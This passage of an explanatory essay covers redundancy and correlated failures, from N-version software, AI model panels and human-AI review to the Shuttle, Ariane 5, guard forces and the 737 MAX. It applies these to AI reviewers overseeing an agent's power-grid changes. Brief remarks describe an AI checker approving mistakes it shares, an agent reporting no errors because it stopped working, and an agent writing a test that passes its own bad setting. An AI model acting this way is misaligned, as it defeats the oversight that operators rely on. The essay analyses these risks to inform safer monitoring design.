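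Choosing a better agent could have helped more than voting. All 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance test also got all of the million inputs right, so any one of them would have beaten the average group. But an operator would not have known this beforehand, and 11 programs for one task don't show that Codex would do as well on other tasks. Ron and colleagues ran each combination of model, tool and language only once, so they could not measure how much repeated attempts by the same agent differ.

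### What a shared specification leaves untested

Every version in these experiments followed the same specification, and so did the program that supplied the correct answers. If the specification had contained a wrong requirement, all the versions could have followed it and voted for the wrong action, and the researchers would have counted this as a success. Bishop warns that software diversity can lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification".

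Separate versions are more useful when a specification is vague, because teams may interpret it differently. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. Comparing the programs exposed seven faults, all due to gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five occurred in only one version, and the other two occurred in two versions. When researchers reran the project, comparing outputs revealed 31 of 33 faults. This worked partly because they investigated all three programs whenever the outputs differed, rather than assuming that the majority was right. The rerun also showed that the original final versions, which everyone had considered perfect, shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test.

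Keeping teams apart can make errors in the requirements harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because this would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against such errors. Airbus did use separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 families.

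The same problem could affect the grid reviewers. If their written instructions omit neighbouring devices, three models from different companies could all follow the instructions correctly and approve a change that makes two devices interfere with each other. Bishop suggests using diversity at the level of the whole system, as in CANDU nuclear reactors, where two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. A grid operator might have one agent check a proposal against the written rules while another, without those rules, simulates the whole grid with the change in place and looks for problems.

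## How often different AI models make the same mistake

An operator who no longer trusts three copies of one reviewer can replace two of them with models from other companies. But the experiments with separately written programs give some reason to doubt that separately developed models will fail on different cases. Researchers can check this directly by running many models on the same questions and counting the errors they share.

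*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models gave the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. For 71 of them, it used recorded answers to about 14,000 questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions had ten options. Pairs drawn from 349 models matched on 42% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

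Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two strangers taking an exam would also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Agreement above chance therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same text. It still matters for voting, because wrong votes can beat the right answer if they gather on one option, but usually can't if they are scattered.

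More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. For models from the same company, the figure was only two percentage points higher. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it was about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more than accuracy. The effect of accuracy fits the Hanabi results, in which copies of the more accurate model shared most of their remaining errors.

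Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most. An AI agent that checks another agent's work could likewise approve mistakes it would make itself.

If two grid reviewers can only approve or reject, the operator needs to know how often both are wrong on the same case. Checking whether their wrong answers match adds no information, because two reviewers that are both wrong must have given the same verdict.

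### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine models from seven companies made the same mistake. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct.

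The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one item if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. When the task was choosing the better of two chatbot replies, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the options made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

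Kohli argues that hard items explain little of this. In a simulation where the judges kept their actual error rates for items of low, medium and high difficulty but otherwise erred independently, the panel was right 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that is easy for people can be hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could therefore still hold if difficulty is defined by what models find hard.

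More sophisticated ways of counting the votes didn't help much. Kohli tried giving more weight to more accurate judges, and tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap.

### The joint failure ceiling

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, approaches the problem through the joint failure rate, the share of questions that every member of a group gets wrong. Call it $J$. Any method that selects one member's answer must then satisfy

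$$P(\text{right}) \le 1 - J$$

because when every member is wrong, there is no right answer to select. The limit applies to votes, to routers (programs that send each question to one model), and to debates that end with the group adopting one member's answer. It doesn't apply to a method that builds a new answer out of several partial ones. The most that any selection method can gain over the best single model is

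$$P(\text{best model wrong}) - J$$

If any one reviewer can block a grid change, the panel approves a dangerous change only when every reviewer misses it, so the panel's rate of wrongful approval equals the reviewers' joint failure rate on dangerous changes.

Chen measured $J$ for 67 models from 21 companies on 330 competition mathematics problems. The best model solved 83.6% of the problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2%. Perfect selection among the models' answers would therefore have solved 94.8%, which is 11.2 percentage points more than the best model.

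Capturing that gain requires knowing which model to trust on each problem. Chen tested four routers, systems that pick a model for each question, using 15 models and an easier mix of questions. The best router captured about 9% of the available gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Another, a language model given descriptions of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

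### What pairwise correlation can't reveal

Developers usually report how strongly the errors of each pair of models are correlated. Chen proves that, with three or more models, these correlations cannot determine $J$. Suppose each of the grid panel's three reviewers misses 10% of dangerous changes, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.4. Any two reviewers then both miss 4.6% of dangerous changes, but the errors of all three could still overlap in very different ways.

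| | Never all wrong together | All wrong together as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Any given pair wrong | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 4.6% |
| Majority wrong | 13.8% | 4.6% |

In one case, whenever two reviewers miss a danger, the third catches it. Letting any one reviewer block a change would then stop every dangerous change, but a majority vote would do worse than a single reviewer. In the other case, whenever two reviewers miss a danger, so does the third, and both rules let through 4.6% of dangerous changes. Comparing the reviewers in pairs can't distinguish these cases, so the operator has to test all three on the same changes and count how often they all fail.

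Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 AI models. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed 5.2%. Such a prediction is exact for two AI models, but in random subsets of the 67, a simpler version of the statistical model underestimated joint failures more as the subsets grew. Chen attributes the gap to a small share of problems that every AI model fails. Adding AI models quickly makes other joint failures very rare but doesn't reduce that share.

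The observed figure is based on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The size of the discrepancy also depends on the method, and an earlier version of the analysis that used the wrong kind of correlation coefficient put it at 32-fold. In programming, Chen found that 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems (7.9%, with an interval from 2.6% to 17.6%). Models clearly do fail together on hard problems, but the exact rate is still uncertain.

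How often models make the same mistake also depends on the form of the question. Chen found no question in a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, every model got the same 10 wrong (12.7%). A panel of five AI models graded these written answers, so shared mistakes by the graders may have affected the count. The difference is still plausible, because with four options and dozens of models, one model will probably pick the right answer by luck. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group look better protected against shared mistakes than it would be in tasks without options to guess from, such as working out why a grid change is dangerous.

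### Mixing model families

Different models fail more independently than copies of one model. Chen compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 in the repeated answers and 0.42 in the answers from different models. With three answers in each group, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Its advantage on the mathematics problems was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

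That comparison matched the models for accuracy, which is essential because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models of unequal quality. On a hard set of questions, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member.

Using models from different companies does little to diversify their errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, which was fewer than the original nine provided.

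In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, a failure that matters more directly for oversight. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, so their comparison of families doesn't describe the models' written answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but both models accepted a false claim slightly more often across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

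A lower correlation can have so little effect because the joint error rate also depends on how often each model is wrong. For two grid reviewers that each miss 10% of dangerous changes, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each reviewer's miss rate to 8% would achieve the same reduction. A model from a more distant family is therefore a poor choice if it is noticeably less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues' mixed pairs included some weaker models, but the benefit was still at most about one percentage point when they removed the accuracy gap by comparing only families with several models. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn more by testing particular pairs than by checking which families the models come from.

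An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. The count misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are the errors that look most like correct agreement.

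Selecting models more carefully can work better than choosing them by family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how differently two models compose their answers, even when the answers mean the same thing, they measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing the answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. They adjusted for the answers' length and characters.

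From the 501,942 possible groups of five, they took the 200 that were most diverse on this measure and compared them with equally accurate groups on ten benchmarks. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the comparison groups gave 12.7. The diverse groups also had 0.39 fewer questions per 100 on which all five members were wrong. Choosing groups whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers than choosing them by this measure. When four of the five members had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were not right more often when they did answer.

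These results are compatible with those of Gorbett and colleagues. A family label is a crude substitute for the differences that matter. Tieman and Markou instead looked for differences in the models' output, held accuracy fixed, and picked extreme groups out of half a million. Even then, about nine tenths of the wrong answers remained. Their benchmarks had short, definite answers, so it is unclear whether the method would help agents that use tools and exchange messages.

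An operator with labelled test cases can directly select models that make different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, an accurate model may add little because it repeats the mistakes of those already chosen. On one medical question, a panel of GPT models averaging 81% accuracy gave the wrong answer, while a mixed panel averaging 72% got it right. The paper's method adds models one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most new information about the right answer. On three datasets, this beat choosing by accuracy alone.

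### When the best model beats the vote

A majority vote among many varied models can be less accurate than one of those models alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. Three other models were also more accurate than the vote. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of those models chose the same wrong option.

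Manrique and colleagues blame the correlated errors. Weak models on the panel probably contributed too, since the weakest was right only 57.7% of the time and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. But weak models can't be the whole explanation, because the average model was right about 75% of the time, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time.

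They also report that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the models collectively knew the answers but that voting could not recover them. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each question had four options. If 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

There were only five questions that every model got wrong, and some of these were unfair. One required a government resolution that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous. A few of Chen's 17 mathematics problems may also have faulty answer keys. With so few shared failures, two or three bad questions would noticeably change the estimate.

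The vote beat the average model by about ten percentage points. In Kohli's main test, the panel also beat the average judge, scoring 72.0% against about 67.5%, while the best judge scored 71.8%. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting protects a buyer who can't tell which version is good. An operator with a few hundred representative test cases can often find a single model that matches or beats the panel at a fraction of the cost. But the best model on past cases may not be the best on a new kind of danger, and a test set may contain few examples of it.

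### People and formal tests as checkers

If AI models resemble one another too closely, a person might make a better second reviewer. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for judging an AI safety assistant by what it adds to a human check. People overlook hazards because they are tired, distracted or used to cutting corners, and a language model has none of these problems. In one example, a laboratory researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, so together they miss only 6% if their misses are independent.

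That 6% comes from multiplying the researcher's miss rate (20%) by the machine's (30%), which assumes their errors are independent. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to the machine, but leaves this out of the calculation. If the correlation were 0.41, both would miss 13.5% of hazards. That is still better than the 20% the researcher misses alone, but the reduction is 6.5 percentage points rather than 14.

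The value of 0.41 comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The group and the model were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

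The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, so the models' errors were more correlated with each other than with people's errors. Sonnet and Gemini were both wrong on about 25% of the test items, while a model and a group of people were both wrong on 21% or 22%. Pairing a model with people therefore has a real advantage, but a small one for the cost of three human reviewers. The raters were recruits from an online platform, and specialists might do better.

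Results vary widely in other comparisons. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a 2026 study of how well models judge research, two specially trained models and a majority of 48 experts judged 89 management pitches. Only the models were right on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. Independent errors at the same rates would have left both wrong on about 19, so the errors were hardly correlated. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and AI errors were positively correlated, strongly so on one benchmark. The study also tested prompts meant to make the models err differently from people, such as asking for contrarian reasoning, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

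Independent errors are also of little use without skill. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of the kind used in legal disputes from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's. A team of people and models would still gain little on images from the two best generators, because people did no better than chance on them and the models detected only 5.9% of the images from one of the two.

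Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as what most of the 100 people had said, so a large enough human panel would always be right.

People can also stop judging independently once they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. On items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time and groups with help only 20.6%. Accuracy was similarly lower with a different form of help, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Groups with help were more accurate on items the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem. On detailed unsafe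 plans for AI agents, people working alone were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the difference, but a grid operator would be wise to have the engineer record a verdict before seeing the AI's.

Combining the separate verdicts is also difficult. Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between a human's answer and an AI's across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. An operator mainly concerned about missed dangers can avoid this choice by letting either the person or the AI block a change, but more changes will be wrongly rejected.

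A formal test, such as a program that compares a relay setting with a fixed limit, should fail for different reasons than a person or a language model. It doesn't get tired and a reassuring cover note can't influence it, but it can miss any danger that its rules don't cover. None of these studies measured how often such tests and AI reviewers make the same mistakes, and the overlap would depend on who wrote the rules. If the agent that proposed a change also wrote its test, one misunderstanding of the grid could produce both a bad setting and a test that passes it.

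## Safeguards that create new failures

Even if the grid operator finds three reviewers whose errors hardly overlap, a program still has to send each one the same proposal, collect the verdicts, decide what to do if one never arrives, and pass the result to the live grid. A single reviewer needs much less coordination. The program can fail too, and apart from von Neumann's, which included unreliable voters, the calculations so far have mostly left out this risk.

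### Parts that manage the other parts

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, calls these connecting parts "managerial" systems. When an airliner loses an engine, for example, an electronic supervisor has to sense the failure, cut the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up for the missing thrust. A manufacturer can't guard against the supervisor's own failure by duplicating it, because something would then have to supervise the pair. Some core parts therefore remain single points of failure that, in the words of a 1993 report Downer quotes, "just have to work correctly".

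The manager that chooses between redundant parts is sometimes a person. In 1989, the pilots of a Boeing 737 responded to trouble in one of its two engines by shutting down the other, which was sound and could have served as a backup. The aircraft crashed at Kegworth in England.

Software that chooses between redundant computers can choose the wrong one. John Rushby's *Formal Methods and Certification* (2008) describes a 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340. Two computers monitored the fuel system, and the one that appeared healthier controlled the output to the aircraft's data network. Both had faults, and the selection logic gave control to the one that could no longer send anything to the network, because it rated that one healthier. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel before the crew landed safely at Amsterdam. A program that picks the "healthiest" of several AI agents could likewise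 pick one that reports no errors because it has stopped doing the work.

Timing differences between redundant computers can cause subtler failures. In the early 1980s, US researchers flew an experimental fighter, the AFTI F-16, with three flight-control computers that each ran on its own clock. According to *Design for validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, the developers feared that lightning or electrical interference could disable all three at once if they ran in step. But computers that run out of step read their sensors at slightly different moments. In lecture slides, Rushby (2009) gives the example of a program that changes mode when a sensor reading passes 100. If the reading is rising, one working computer may get 99.9 and another 100.1, so they enter different modes and send different commands. A voter that treats disagreement as a fault may then exclude a working computer.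 Widening the permitted difference prevents this, but real faults then take longer to detect.

Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, reports that the AFTI programme lost more test time to design oversights than to failed components. The hardware was excellent, but many of the problems in flight came from unexpected interactions between the separate clocks and the redundancy-management software. Three AI reviewers that each query a live power grid could falsely disagree for a similar reason, since a line may trip between the first query and the last. Giving all three the same snapshot would prevent this, but any error in the snapshot would mislead all three.

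### The Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers, and four of them ran the same primary software. John Garman, a manager in NASA's Shuttle software division, explains why there were four in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). The Shuttle had to keep working fully after one failure and return safely after a second. Outvoting a faulty computer takes three, so the Shuttle needed four at the start to still have three when the second failure came. This protected well against hardware failures, but a serious software error could have stopped all four computers at once, so in 1976 the project decided to run different software on the fifth. Rockwell wrote this backup and IBM wrote the primary software, but both companies worked from the same requirements and used the same programming language and compiler.

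The backup had to follow the flight closely enough to take over at any moment, so it read the sensor data that the primary computers requested over shared data lines. If a request came at an unexpected time, the backup ignored that line, so that a malfunctioning primary system could not feed it bad data. This protection worked only if the timing of requests was predictable, but the primary software had no fixed timetable and always ran the most urgent task first. Late in development, programmers changed the primary software to start all but a few of its repeating tasks from a common counter.

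The failure then developed as follows:

1. When technicians switched on the first computer, it calculated a start time for the counter that would line up with the Shuttle's telemetry, the stream of measurements sent to the ground. The calculation needed the current time.
2. The primary computers normally avoided reading the clock, because tiny differences between their readings could make them act on different cycles. They used the next entry in their list of scheduled tasks, which was always close to the current time and identical in all four. Only the first computer was supposed to read the clock, because its list would be empty.
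3. About two years before the flight, programmers inserted a routine before this calculation. It contained a short delay, which put an entry in the list. The first computer then used that entry instead of the clock, at first without ill effect.
4. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to cure an unrelated overload. This created a 1-in-67 chance that the calculated start time would appear to have passed already.
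5. When that happened, the operating system moved the start back by one cycle. Almost every task then ran a cycle late. The few that did not use the counter ran on time, which made them a cycle early relative to everything else.

That 1-in-67 event happened when technicians switched on the first computer, 30 hours before the planned launch on April 10, 1981. The primary system ran without trouble until about 20 minutes before launch, when the crew started the backup. Requests for commands from Mission Control appeared one cycle early, so the backup ignored two of the four groups of data lines and could not synchronise. For about an hour, engineers assumed the backup was at fault. Restarting the computers would probably have fixed the problem, but they were helping to manage a fully fuelled vehicle. NASA called off the launch, restarted the computers that night, and launched two days later.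 Engineers found the full explanation about eight hours after take-off.

The fault had apparently appeared once in laboratory testing, four months earlier. But most simulations skipped the full start-up, and because the fault had only a 1-in-67 chance of occurring, testers who tried again would usually see nothing wrong.

According to Garman, the timing error was not critical to flight. It stopped the launch because the backup needed precise timing that the primary system did not. Engineers on the project still disagreed about whether the backup made the Shuttle more reliable than it would have been if the primary software had matured alone. The backup complicated the design, and Garman suggests it may also have been a crutch. Still, this failure happened on the ground and delayed the launch by two days, while a software error that stopped all four primary computers in flight could have killed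 the crew.

### Ariane 5 and its identical backup

A backup failed to protect the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on June 4, 1996. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reconstructed the events in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems to measure its position and movement. Their hardware and software were identical, and one was active while the other ran alongside it as a hot standby. Both used software from the earlier Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the developers kept the function because the software had worked well.

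One of the software's internal values depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. The software converted this value into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. Developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed those values would stay within safe limits and wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%.

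About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence began, the value became too large. The standby unit shut down first, because its specification required the processor to stop after any such error. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped, so it read a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, air pressure tore it apart, and the self-destruct system fired.

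Lions and the rest of the board blamed both the number error and the decision to shut down the processor, which they traced to a habit within the Ariane programme of preparing only for random hardware failures. If one unit breaks at random, switching it off and using the other is sensible. Here, the shutdown rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment" because of an error in a function that no longer served any purpose. Without a backup, engineers would have had much less reason to choose an automatic shutdown. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates after an error, and that developers assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct.

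Developers of agent teams often want a similar rule, under which a program stops any agent that makes an error and gives its task to a new copy. This can work if the error is random, as with the badly formatted answers that MAKER discarded in the Towers of Hanoi. If the task itself causes the error, each new copy will fail too. After the second failure, a grid operator would do better to keep the present setting and call an engineer.

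The board also found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. The developers had replaced the two units with software models in their full-system simulations, partly because they considered the real units already proven. An operator would leave a similar gap by testing each AI reviewer separately and then testing the voting program with invented verdicts.

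### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general explanation for accidents of this kind in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to notice a problem and improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of what might go wrong. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

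Redundancy usually adds complexity, since every new part can interact with the old ones. As Downer recounts, Perrow argued that the Shuttle's extensive redundancy made it hard even for its designers to predict. Extra parts can also do direct damage when they fail. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded in flight. The other two engines still gave enough thrust, but fragments had cut all three hydraulic systems. Engineers had considered it practically impossible to lose all three together.

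Downer uses an invented aircraft to show how this can make more engines worse. It can fly on one engine, each engine independently fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With $n$ engines, the chance that none explodes is $0.99^n$, and the chance that all of them fail without exploding is $0.09^n$. The risk of disaster is therefore

$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - (0.99^n - 0.09^n)$$

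The calculated risk is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. A second engine removes most of the risk, but each engine after that adds more risk from explosions than it removes from loss of thrust. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

An AI reviewer that can change live settings can directly cause an accident, unlike one that can only submit a verdict. Giving the credentials only to the voting program, as in the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, removes that risk but makes a failure of the voting program more serious.

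Perrow's theory gives no measure of how much redundancy is too much, and other researchers draw a more favourable conclusion from organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. Downer cites work by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts that identifies redundancy as one of these organisations' main strategies. Perrow's theory is more useful for judging where extra reviewers are likely to cause trouble. For example, a confused panel reviewing tomorrow's relay settings can wait for a person, so that task is loosely coupled. Cutting load during a cascade is tightly coupled because there are only a few minutes to act, and the panel's confusion could use them up.

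### More guards, less security

Using people as backups for one another creates further problems, because they know about each other. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, and gave three reasons.

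Extra guards can introduce a hidden common failure, such as an insider who works for the attackers and can defeat the whole force. If each guard independently had a 1% chance of being such an insider, a force of five would have a 4.9% chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 would have an 18% chance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written by Sagan and the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

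Guards may also do less when they expect others to compensate, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, and apparently none noticed that some switches were upside down. One accident can't show that a smaller group would have noticed, so experiments on shirking give better evidence.

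Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected, which Sagan calls overcompensation. A company that trusts its larger guard force might store more dangerous material at the site. Downer suggests that something similar contributed to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints were a problem, but each joint had a second ring as a backup, and no failure had yet breached both.

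On the grid, engineers might check their proposals less carefully once they know that three AI reviewers will read them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. A single reviewer lets through 10 of these, and a panel of three with an error correlation of 0.4 lets through 5.7 under the mixture model. If carelessness raised the number of dangerous proposals to 176, the panel would also let through 10, as many as the single reviewer did. With independent errors, this would happen at 357 dangerous proposals. Testing the reviewers would not reveal the problem, because they could perform as well as before. The operator would have to track the quality of the proposals.

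Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards are not like independent machine parts, and adds that a site that expands quickly may overwork its guards or relax its background checks. But he points out that Sagan's argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and Sagan did not recommend against adding them.

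The benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how quickly shirking grows. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried three alternatives. In two, each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. In the third, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each added guard, up to the tenth, makes everyone 1.2 times as effective. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

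| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each | Times 1.2 each, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

The best number of guards is two in the first version, five in the second and higher in the others. Bunn considers the first version the least plausible of the shirking models, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that six guards are worthless. There were no public data to show which version is right.

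Larger numbers can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight, and it would have enough people for a two-person rule. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but 20 guards could probably cope. So a larger force is more likely to include an insider, but the damage one insider can do may shrink. Bunn recommends measuring these effects in exercises with mock attackers, though guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

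Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms, with managers who hire more guards whenever security seems too low. With infiltration alone, security rose at first and then fell, because the force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it. Shirking and overcompensation did not reverse the gains by themselves, but shirking made infiltration worse by increasing the need to hire. When supervision grew along with the force, security reached the desired level. The simulation's numbers were assumptions, including a limit that kept shirking from reducing any guard's effectiveness below 55%, so enough extra guards would always make up for it. Sagan's assumption of a steeper drop in effectiveness would give the opposite result.

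### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Leaving out a backup can be far worse than adding one. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down if one sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack).

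The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS acted on only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. This made the crew the backup for a faulty sensor, but they had to work out what was happening amid several other warnings. Downer had noted years earlier that manufacturers can leave a difficult part of a safety argument to the pilots, whose reliability regulators assess separately.

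Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A disagreement is enough to trigger a safe response, as with the paired programs on the Airbus A310, because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. The comparison may sometimes switch MCAS off needlessly, but that is much less dangerous than acting on a false reading. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, and using it required no elaborate coordination.

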